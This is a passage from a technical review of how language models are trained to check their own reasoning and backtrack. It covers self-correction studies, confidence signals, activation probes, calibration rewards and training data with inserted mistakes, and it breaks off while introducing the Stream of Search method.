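# Self-verification training for language models: how models are taught to notice doubt and backtrack, and how far it extends their reasoning

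## What self-verification training is and where it came from

Self-verification training is a family of methods for teaching a language model to check its own work while it solves a problem. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Self-verification training adjusts such a model further so that it judges whether its steps or answers are correct and, if it judges them wrong, goes back to an earlier point and tries again. Researchers have worked mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers. Most of their controlled studies use openly available models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the findings may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

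### How an early mistake spreads

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An ordinary model never erases anything, so if it wrongly writes on the third line that 17 × 24 is 398, that error is part of the input for the fourth line. Backtracking means abandoning the current line of work and resuming from an earlier point. The model normally does this by writing that it is going back, and the wrong passage stays in its input.

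Small error rates compound quickly over a long solution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) works out the simplest case, in which each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake. A solution of t steps is then entirely right with probability p^t, and the chance of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance drops to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 693.

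Real models depart from this picture, because mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The larger that share, the worse the model did at turn 100, even though it was scored only on whether its latest addition was right, not on whether the total it started from was correct. Their explanation is that a model trained largely to continue text will continue an error-filled text with more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect too.

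Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out working before each answer, did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to simply continue the text, or the models may benefit because the software discards their earlier working between turns. If the second reason is the main one, the result offers less reassurance about a single long solution, where the earlier working is not discarded. Errors can also be hard to spot in longer projects. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes cases in which a model makes a small early slip, such as omitting a filter from a database query, then treats the result as fact in later steps and reaches a conclusion that is internally consistent but wrong.

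### Reasoning traces and the two kinds of training

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes while working towards an answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long trace before answering. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that the scientific interpretation of these traces remains unsettled, but there is little doubt that they are useful in practice. On the running-total task, with all the words given at once, the large model DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. A model can also use its trace to check its work.

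Developers shape reasoning traces in two main ways. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example texts and adjust the model's parameters to make each next token in those examples more probable. Because the model learns by imitation, it learns to check its work only if the examples include checking, which solutions written by people often leave out.

In the usual procedure for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, described by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, the model writes several solutions to a problem. A rule-based program scores each one by comparing its final answer with a reference answer, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring solutions more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm, the update weights each attempt by the difference between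 its score and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average, so the group provides no training signal. Because the weight applies to the whole attempt, a check that corrected the answer is reinforced no more than an irrelevant remark beside it. Training can therefore make checking more frequent without making it more useful.

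### Checking, revising and being checked

The term "self-correction" often covers three activities that need separate evidence. A model may check its work within a solution. For example, after writing that 17 × 24 is 398, it may recompute 340 + 68, get 408 and continue from there. It may also revise a finished answer, usually because a second prompt asks it to look again. Or something outside the model, such as a calculator, a set of software tests or another model, may judge the work and report back. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call correction of intermediate steps "generation-time" and correction of finished answers "post-hoc", and they treat the source of the feedback as a separate question.

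How well correction works depends heavily on the source of the feedback. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, tabulates results in arithmetic, commonsense questions, planning and code. Correction without outside help had mixed and often negative effects, whereas external or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every row. A system that does well with a test suite attached has therefore not demonstrated self-verification. Reinforcement learning is slightly less clear-cut, because a verifier with the reference answers is used in training, but the model has only its own judgement when it later meets a new problem.

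### The correction accounting

Whatever the method, a correction changes accuracy in only two ways. It can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one. Hence:

final accuracy = first accuracy + wrong-to-right changes − right-to-wrong changes

with every term a share of all the problems. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) adds two rates that explain where the changes come from. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it spoils.

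Suppose a model's first answers are right 60% of the time, and revision repairs 10% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones. It gains 10% of 40, or 4 points, and loses 5% of 60, or 3 points, so it ends at 61%. With the same two rates, a model that starts at 90% gains 1 point, loses 4.5, and ends at 86.5%. Revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate divided by the harm rate exceeds the ratio of right to wrong first answers. That threshold rises with initial accuracy, from 1.5 for the first model to 9 for the second.

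Repeating the revision does not solve this problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) analyzes the case where each round sees only the previous answer and the two rates stay fixed for a given question. Accuracy then converges to the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates, whatever its starting value. For a set of equally difficult questions with the rates above, that limit is 10/15, or about 67%, so the weaker model's accuracy would rise slowly towards it and the stronger model's would fall to it.

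The same accounting applies to checks inside a solution, but there is no finished first answer to grade, so an investigator has to establish what the model would have answered without the check. The accounting also leaves out the extra tokens that checking takes. The model could have used the same tokens for several fresh attempts and a majority vote.

### From prompting to training

Researchers first hoped that a good prompt would be enough to make models correct their own answers. Around 2023, several groups reported that models improved their answers when asked to criticise them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined these reports without giving the model any outside feedback, a condition they named intrinsic self-correction. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again.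 They also ran a version that used the answer key to stop revision as soon as the answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
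| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column reproduces the gains that earlier work had reported. Those gains arise because an answer key prevents the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, so revision cannot lower accuracy. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed more mathematics answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On the multiple-choice commonsense questions, Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards another plausible option. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

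Some drops in these experiments are stronger evidence than others. For all models except GPT-3.5, the mathematics and commonsense tests used samples of 200 questions, and with one milder review prompt GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% in mathematics, a difference of one question. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two reviews, a drop too large to be explained by sampling. Huang and colleagues also compared debate with majority voting, using the same number of responses for each. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated a problem over nine responses, accuracy reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

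Kamoi and colleagues then surveyed the wider literature and found the same flaws repeatedly. Some studies had used answer keys. Others had started with a poor prompt, so the "correction" merely added instructions that the first prompt should have included. In the remaining studies, they found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone in general tasks, except where checking is unusually easy, such as listing items that the model can verify one by one. Models could repair an answer when they received reliable feedback, so the bottleneck was producing that feedback, which meant finding the error. The survey also found that fine-tuning could teach models to give feedback, though many of the methods for doing so needed more than 100,000 examples. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) later split the task into detecting that something is wrong, locating it and correcting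 it, since a model may manage one of these and fail at the next.

The negative result of 2023 applies to the models available then. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that prompting newer models to revise their answers improved results on every benchmark tested, when pooled across models. Revision also changed some right answers to wrong ones. These changes made up at most 2.1% of answers on the SAT benchmark but as much as 13.25% on two much harder collections of questions.

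By then most attention had moved from prompting to reinforcement learning. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewarded correction directly. But self-checking became famous through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model called R1-Zero without rewarding self-checking. Its developers took a base model of 671 billion parameters, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only right answers and a prescribed layout. On the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek's researchers also counted ten words they associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training.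 Guo, Yang and colleagues wrote in the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), that self-verification and reflection "seemed to emerge organically".

These measurements show that rewarding only the answers can produce a model that solves problems much better, writes more and uses more words that express doubt, but they don't show that the doubt caused the improvement. The ten words include "but" and "however", which appear in any long argument. "Wait" became frequent only after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum response length, which they credit for a jump in both length and accuracy.

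DeepSeek's report supports its claim that the model rethinks its work with an example, the much-quoted "aha moment". Partway through an equation with nested square roots, the model writes "Wait, wait" and starts again. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, the steps printed after it repeat the same squaring, and the excerpt ends before an answer. There may be an error in the lines DeepSeek left out, but the published example does not show the model catching one. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) later found that such changes of course seldom raise accuracy.

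DeepSeek itself also qualified the idea that self-verification "emerges" from reinforcement learning. The base model's training text included a good deal of worked reasoning, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so reinforcement learning may have amplified a habit that was already present. Unlike R1-Zero, the finished R1 also learned from thousands of example traces that DeepSeek collected to train it.

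Developers who deliberately train a model to check its work must first decide what counts as a sign of trouble in a partial solution, then find examples of mistakes followed by recoveries. A reward for correction must encourage repairs without encouraging the model to make errors just to fix them. The model may also need separate training in judging its own answers, and a rule for when an unfavourable judgement should make it backtrack or stop. Evaluators first need to establish whether rechecking changes the model's answers, and whether the changes are for better or worse. They can then ask whether the training added ability or only drew on what the base model could already do, and whether any gain extends beyond mathematics.

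## Choosing a signal that a solution is going wrong

To backtrack at the right moment, a model needs a signal that its solution is going wrong. Researchers have mainly tried three signals. Token entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next token. Verbalised confidence is the probability of being right that the model states when asked. A probe is a small separate classifier that estimates correctness from the numbers the model computes internally as it writes.

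Researchers often use two measures to judge these signals. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step or answer gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

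A signal can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to recheck.

### Token entropy

If p_t(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v at position t, the entropy at that position is

H(p_t) = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

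With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, about 0.06 when two tokens split it 99 to 1, and 0.69 when they split it equally. The model already computes these probabilities, so calculating entropy takes very little extra computation and no training.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, so it can miss a wrong step that the model takes without hesitation. It can be low when the model copies a wrong number from an earlier line, and it can also be high simply because a sentence could continue in several equally good ways. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested this on arithmetic problems of two to four steps, using models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced an earlier answer in the record with a wrong one and checked which signals distinguished the altered records from the clean ones. For the instruction-tuned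 models they report, which were not trained to write long reasoning traces, the highest entropy in the response had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, no better than chance. In a 4-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode switched on, the AUROC was 0.308, because responses that built on an error were less uncertain than the others.

Token probabilities also become less reliable as a solution goes on. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that their calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Tracking the model's uncertainty about the final answer after each step worked better. Keeping only the solutions in which that uncertainty fell steadily left 73.7% of the questions and raised accuracy on them by 5.8 points. This took about 1,500 tokens per question, which gives up much of the savings in compute. Some researchers nevertheless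 use high entropy to trigger reconsideration, and whether that helps depends as much on how well the model reconsiders as on how well entropy signals a mistake.

### Stated confidence at the moment of error

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage takes only a few tokens and works even with models whose internals are private. The number also becomes part of the text, so it can influence what the model writes next. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested whether the number falls when a step goes wrong.

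Theron collected 15,200 attempts at school and competition mathematics problems by four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion parameters. After each step, the model wrote two percentages, one for that step alone and one for the whole solution so far. For each model, Theron then kept only the problems it solved between 15% and 85% of the time, which excludes those it could not solve at all. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, marked the first wrong step in each attempt without seeing the percentages. On 100 solutions from a benchmark with human-marked errors, it picked the same step as the humans 85 times.

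This left 2,017 attempts with an error. At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was 95.1% for Qwen, 97.2% for Llama, 99.2% for Mistral and 99.9% for Phi-4. In error-free attempts, the averages were almost the same, at 95.5%, 99.3%, 99.8% and 100% respectively. Llama's confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of its first errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The other models' confidence fell that much at no more than 1.6% of first errors.

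Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track. Later steps are therefore off track more often, and step number alone predicts whether a step is off track with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. To remove this effect, Theron compared steps only with others at the same position in a solution. Stated confidence then had an AUROC between 0.500 (Phi-4) and 0.561 (Llama), so a controller that used it to prune solutions would be choosing almost at random.

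The models did respond to doubt from outside. Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. To measure how a false alarm affects accuracy, Theron did the same after correct steps. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

| Model | After a wrong step, marked 95% | After a wrong step, marked 10% | Gain (points) | After a right step, marked 95% | After a right step, marked 10% | Loss (points) |
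|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 6.3 | 92.6% | 89.1% | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 10.2 | 81.8% | 68.8% | 13.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 3.7 | 69.7% | 62.1% | 7.6 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 22.5 | 93.8% | 75.7% | 18.1 |

In a second version, the prompt told the model to re-examine its earlier steps whenever its overall rating was below 50%. This increased the gain in every model except Mistral, to as much as 35.0 points in Phi-4, but it also produced the largest loss, 22.8 points, in Llama. Llama had learned to act on a low number whether or not the earlier steps were right. With the instruction and a 10% mark, it used backtracking language in 92.3% of continuations from wrong steps and 91.7% of those from right steps.

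Phi-4's figures are the least certain, because only 25 problems fell within the required range of difficulty for it. Theron did not test token entropy or ask the models to judge their steps in a separate pass. The failure may therefore lie in how these models express confidence while solving, and they might still be able to judge a step afterward.

### How accurate an alarm has to be

An alarm helps when it falls on a wrong step and harms when it falls on a right one. Its precision, π, is the share of alarms that fall on wrong steps. If a justified alarm raises the chance of a right answer by G points and a false one lowers it by L points, the average effect of an alarm is

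πG − (1 − π)L

This is positive when π is greater than L/(G + L), the break-even precision. For Llama without the extra instruction, G is 10.2 and L is 13.0, so the break-even precision is 13.0/23.2, or 56%. An alarm with 70% precision would gain 3.2 points on average each time it went off, and one with 40% precision would lose 3.7. Across the four models, the break-even precision ranges from 36% for Qwen to 67% for Mistral without the extra instruction, and from about 21% for Phi-4 to 81% for Mistral with it.

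These thresholds may be somewhat too low. Theron measured the gain against a forced mark of 95%, with which Llama recovered from 10.6% of its errors. When Llama kept the percentages it had written itself, it recovered from 13.4%, which reduces the gain to 7.4 points. If the loss on correct steps stayed at 13.0 points, the break-even precision would be 64%.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose one step in ten is wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 80 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so its precision is 47%. On Theron's figures, acting on these flags would make Llama less accurate, even though the monitor catches most of the wrong steps and flags few of the right ones.

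False alarms also accumulate over a solution. In Theron's example, a monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. If the first error comes at step six, the probability that the monitor flags none of the five correct steps before it is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

### Reading correctness from activations

At each of its layers, a language model computes a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, for every token. These numbers are known as activations or a hidden state. A simple probe takes one such list, h, and estimates the probability of an error as σ(w·h + b), where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Fitting a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of solutions already marked right or wrong. Running it adds very little computation.

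Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared how well a probe and signals requiring less or more compute separated right solutions from wrong ones. They used Qwen2.5-3B and 200 mathematics problems.

| Signal | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.953 | One pass through the model |
| Agreement among five attempts | 0.823 | Five times the generation |
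| Probability of "true" when the model is asked if its answer is right | 0.721 | One query |
| Average probability of the written tokens | 0.676 | None |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 | One query |

The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones, so its activations held far more information about correctness than its ratings did. But on new problems, the probe did best with this model. The same method reached 0.811 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.737 with Qwen2.5-7B.

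A probe may succeed partly by detecting hard problems, which would not help a model tell whether a particular attempt has gone wrong. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The probe gave the wrong attempts clearly higher error scores in three of four instruction-tuned models, and only slightly higher scores in the fourth. The difference disappeared in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts for that model.

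Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied long reasoning traces from six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A model may reach several answers in one trace, so they split each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check" and had another model extract and grade the answer in each part. They then trained a probe to predict whether each answer was correct from the activations at the end of its part. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 on most of the mathematics and logic datasets, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. Its calibration error was 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

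The probe could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy was 79% at the end of a part and 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the same model once the estimated probability that its answer was right reached a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. The model had therefore been writing a good deal of text after reaching an answer that the probe could already identify, from the model's activations, as probably right.

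Zhang and colleagues' probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems, but less well to logic. For the same 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.82 on new problems of that kind and 0.56 on logic questions. Even a probe trained on logic questions reached only 0.67 on them. A developer would probably need labelled examples for each new type of task.

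Backtracking requires finding the step that went wrong, which is much harder than judging a complete answer to decide whether to stop early. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied this problem in Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. By restarting the model many times from points along each failed trace, they identified traces that a single step had ruined, meaning that almost no continuation from that step onwards reached the right answer.

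Their probe separated right traces from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking phrases, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, so activations added little beyond these features. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger gap with Qwen2.5-3B, where the activations after the first step gave an AUROC of 0.79 and the text of that step only 0.59. One likely reason is that reasoning models write out their checks and hesitations, while fewer than 1% of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions contained hedging language.

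For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe still rated 81% of the traces ruined by a single step as more likely right than wrong at their end. No single probe located the ruinous step better than a rule that picked a late step based on the trace's length. The larger model's estimated chance of success dipped at that step compared with other steps at a similar depth, but too little to locate it.

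Goel and colleagues' experiment with altered records shows another limit. Their probe detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but was near chance at predicting which of the altered records would lead to a wrong final answer. Most of the detection signal was already there after the model's first layer, which is very early for a model to have redone the arithmetic, so the probe may have partly picked up on numbers that looked out of place. However, it also worked on types of error left out of its training.

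A good probe also does not automatically make a model better at repair. When Yuan and colleagues told a 3-billion-parameter model to revise its solutions, accuracy fell from 60% to 57%. Asking for revision only when the first answer was known to be wrong raised accuracy from 60% to just 61%. Using the probe to choose among 12 attempts gave 62%, while a majority vote gave 75%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is a by-product of the model's reasoning and does not control it.

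That conclusion may not hold for models trained to check themselves. For *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1's recipe to train a model on an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They could disable the model's self-verification by switching off as few as three attention heads, which carry information between tokens. At least in this narrow case, the checking depended on identifiable parts of the network.

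### Confidence and backtracking in reasoning models

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found a closer link between confidence and behaviour than Theron did. They gave three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, and looked at what happened whenever a model proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped. The models made about eight proposals per trace on average, but about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, so the models usually reconsidered an answer and came back to it.

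At each proposal, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence asking the model for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a model that would nearly always write 9 could still show small differences in confidence. They then averaged the activations separately for 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence proposals, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that they could add to or subtract from the model's activations as it ran.

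Adding the direction made the model less likely to continue with a word such as "wait" or "but", and subtracting it made such words more likely. For Qwen3 32B, adding it lowered the probability by 22 percentage points, while subtracting it raised the probability by 42. When the researchers kept adding a suitable amount of the direction after a mid-trace proposal, the three models wrote on average 1,323 fewer tokens and made about four fewer further proposals, with little change in accuracy. But when they added it from the start, one model's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because the model became too confident at steps where backtracking would have been useful.

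This shows that changing the internal state can change backtracking, but not how much the models rely on that state without intervention. The correlation between stated confidence and stopping was only 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a trace. Perfect agreement would have given only about 0.6, because there are many more proposals than stopping points. The correlation across proposals was 0.01 in traces that ended with a wrong answer. Reading the confidence direction from the activations did better in two of the models, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64 on a balanced set of proposals, but showed no relationship in the third.

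Theron's models were smaller and had no training in long reasoning, which probably explains part of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues compared a reasoning model built on Llama-3.1-8B with the ordinary instruction-tuned version, which Theron also tested. A probe on the instruction-tuned version was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its calibration was much worse too. Yuan and colleagues' probe still reached 0.811 on that version, so the activations do contain useful information about whether a finished solution is right, but the percentages the model stated during a solution conveyed hardly any of that information.

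It also matters when the signal is measured. Theron's models rated each step immediately after writing it, before doing anything that might expose a mistake. Cheng and colleagues asked the model about a proposed answer, often after it had checked that answer several times. Subhnil and colleagues' results suggest that using a reasoning model would not by itself solve Theron's problem, since even probes on such models could not reliably find the failing step.

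The two studies also measured different outcomes. Theron asked whether confidence distinguishes right steps from wrong ones, while Cheng and colleagues asked whether it affects the decision to continue. Confidence can lead a model to stop even when its answer is wrong. No experiment here varies model type and place of measurement separately, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the difference in results.

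### Training the confidence itself

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, so it provides no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, after its answer. They changed the reward to

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated at 90% scores 0 − 0.9², or −0.81, while the same answer stated at 20% scores −0.04. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90% and only 0.36 at 20%, so the model cannot do well by always claiming to be unsure.

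The best policy under this reward is to be honest about one's chances. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The reward's slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic penalty for miscalibration, used in much of machine learning, lacks this second property. It subtracts −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. An answer with an even chance of being right, honestly stated at 50% confidence, then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% confidence scores 0, which is better. Damani and colleagues avoid this incentive by using a penalty that is bounded and small enough relative to the reward for being right.

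A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. Compared with training on the ordinary reward, calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.1% on HotpotQA and from 72.9% to 72.7% on mathematics. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA and from 0.47 to 0.67 on mathematics. The trained confidence can therefore rank answers to some extent, but the gain in calibration is much more impressive.

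A separate model trained only to judge the mathematics answers ranked them better, with an AUROC of 0.78, but this requires training and running a second model. A linear probe reached 0.65. On subjects outside the training data, the new reward still left calibration errors of 0.21 and 0.25, about half those of the ordinary reward. It also makes responses longer if the model first writes an analysis of its uncertainty, raising the average on HotpotQA from 92 tokens to 249. Without the analysis, the average was 113 tokens and the calibration error was 0.09.

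Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used supervised fine-tuning instead. They had a model answer each school mathematics question ten times and used the percentage of right answers as the confidence label for that question, so seven right answers gave a label of 70. They then trained the model to write that number after its solution. The training adjusted only the probability of the confidence text, and no example showed the model how to check its work.

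The share of responses with self-verification still rose, from under 1.5% to 20% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, as judged by GPT-4.1. It was highest where the model stated low confidence. The model's accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, its calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.06, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters improved less, from 67.9% to 69.6% in accuracy and from 0.50 to 0.68 in AUROC.

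The effect is possible because the same parameters produce both the solution and the confidence, so training one can alter the other. When Jang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the Llama model's accuracy was 2.1 points lower than with the correct labels, which removed most of the gain, and its responses became shorter. On harder mathematics problems, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%, while the Qwen model's rose only from 55.0% to 56.4%. The large difference between the two gains makes it doubtful that checking alone accounts for the Llama result, and the study did not measure how many answers the checks corrected.

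Both training methods teach the model to rate a completed answer. A model that must decide partway through a solution whether to backtrack needs a rating of the work so far, and labels for partial work are harder to obtain. When Jang and colleagues moved the confidence question from after the solution to before it, accuracy fell below the original model's. The drop was largest when the training did nothing to keep solutions close to those of the original model.

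## Building training data that contains mistakes and recoveries

A model that detects an error still has to recover from it. Worked solutions seldom show how to recover because, as Ye, Xu and colleagues point out in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), writers who notice a wrong line usually delete it.

This omission affects what the model learns. For a problem x with solution steps s₁ to sₙ, supervised fine-tuning minimises

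−Σₖ log p(sₖ | x, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

Polished solutions contain only correct steps, so training on them never directly adjusts what the model writes after a wrong step. Developers can fill this gap with examples that include a wrong step followed by a recovery. However, a model trained to predict every token in these examples may also learn to make the mistakes.

### Inserting mistakes into correct solutions

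Ye and colleagues tested this risk in 2024 with computer-generated word problems, in which each quantity depends on others and the arithmetic is very easy. The most common mistake was starting to compute a quantity before knowing the values it depends on, so the researchers could generate realistic mistakes at will. Before each step, with probability r, their program inserted the name of a quantity that was not yet computable, followed by a special token meaning "go back". After each insertion, it made the same random choice again, so a step could have several false starts. The average number of false starts per step is r/(1 − r), which is 0.25 when r is 0.2 and 1 when r is 0.5.

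The models were trained from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on problems with up to 23. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data trained on fewer problems. On the 23-operation problems, accuracy rose from 77.7% with no inserted mistakes to 83.9% with a mistake rate (r) of 0.05, 91.6% at 0.2 and 93.6% at 0.5. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that these models were tiny, with 124 million parameters.

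The models did not learn to make mistakes habitually. With r at 0.2, they backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. To see why, suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples go wrong at that point. Each correct continuation then has a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one about 0.06, so a model that picks the most likely continuation still picks a correct one. Leaving the mistakes out of the loss (masking) made little difference.

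Detecting errors helped much less. Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on correct solutions and had it regenerate any step that a probe flagged as a mistake. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose only from about 78% to 80%. The probe was 99% accurate across all quantities, but it detected only about 60% of the mistakes the model made. A perfect detector helped much more, though the model still had to find the right step by chance.

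Ye and colleagues also found that recovery was hard to add later. They fine-tuned a model that had seen only correct solutions, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model's average accuracy across all their tests was 91.8% before fine-tuning and, with r at 0.2, between 85.2% and 92.9% afterward, depending on the settings. Continuing to train all the parameters raised accuracy to 96.9%. They therefore recommended including mistakes in a model's initial training.

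Real mathematics texts do not come with a program that can generate mistakes, so Ye and colleagues created false starts by taking the opening of a later step in the same solution and inserting it earlier. At a rate (r) of 0.1, this raised average accuracy from 91.8% to 95.5%, but at 0.5 it lowered accuracy to 74.6%. Genuine mistakes at the same rate gave 97.5%. One possible reason for the gap is that some of the borrowed steps could already be computed, so the model also learned to abandon good steps.

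### Writing out a search

The false starts in those examples are only a few words long, but in harder problems a wrong choice may look reasonable for several steps. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on complete searches, including the dead ends. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target.

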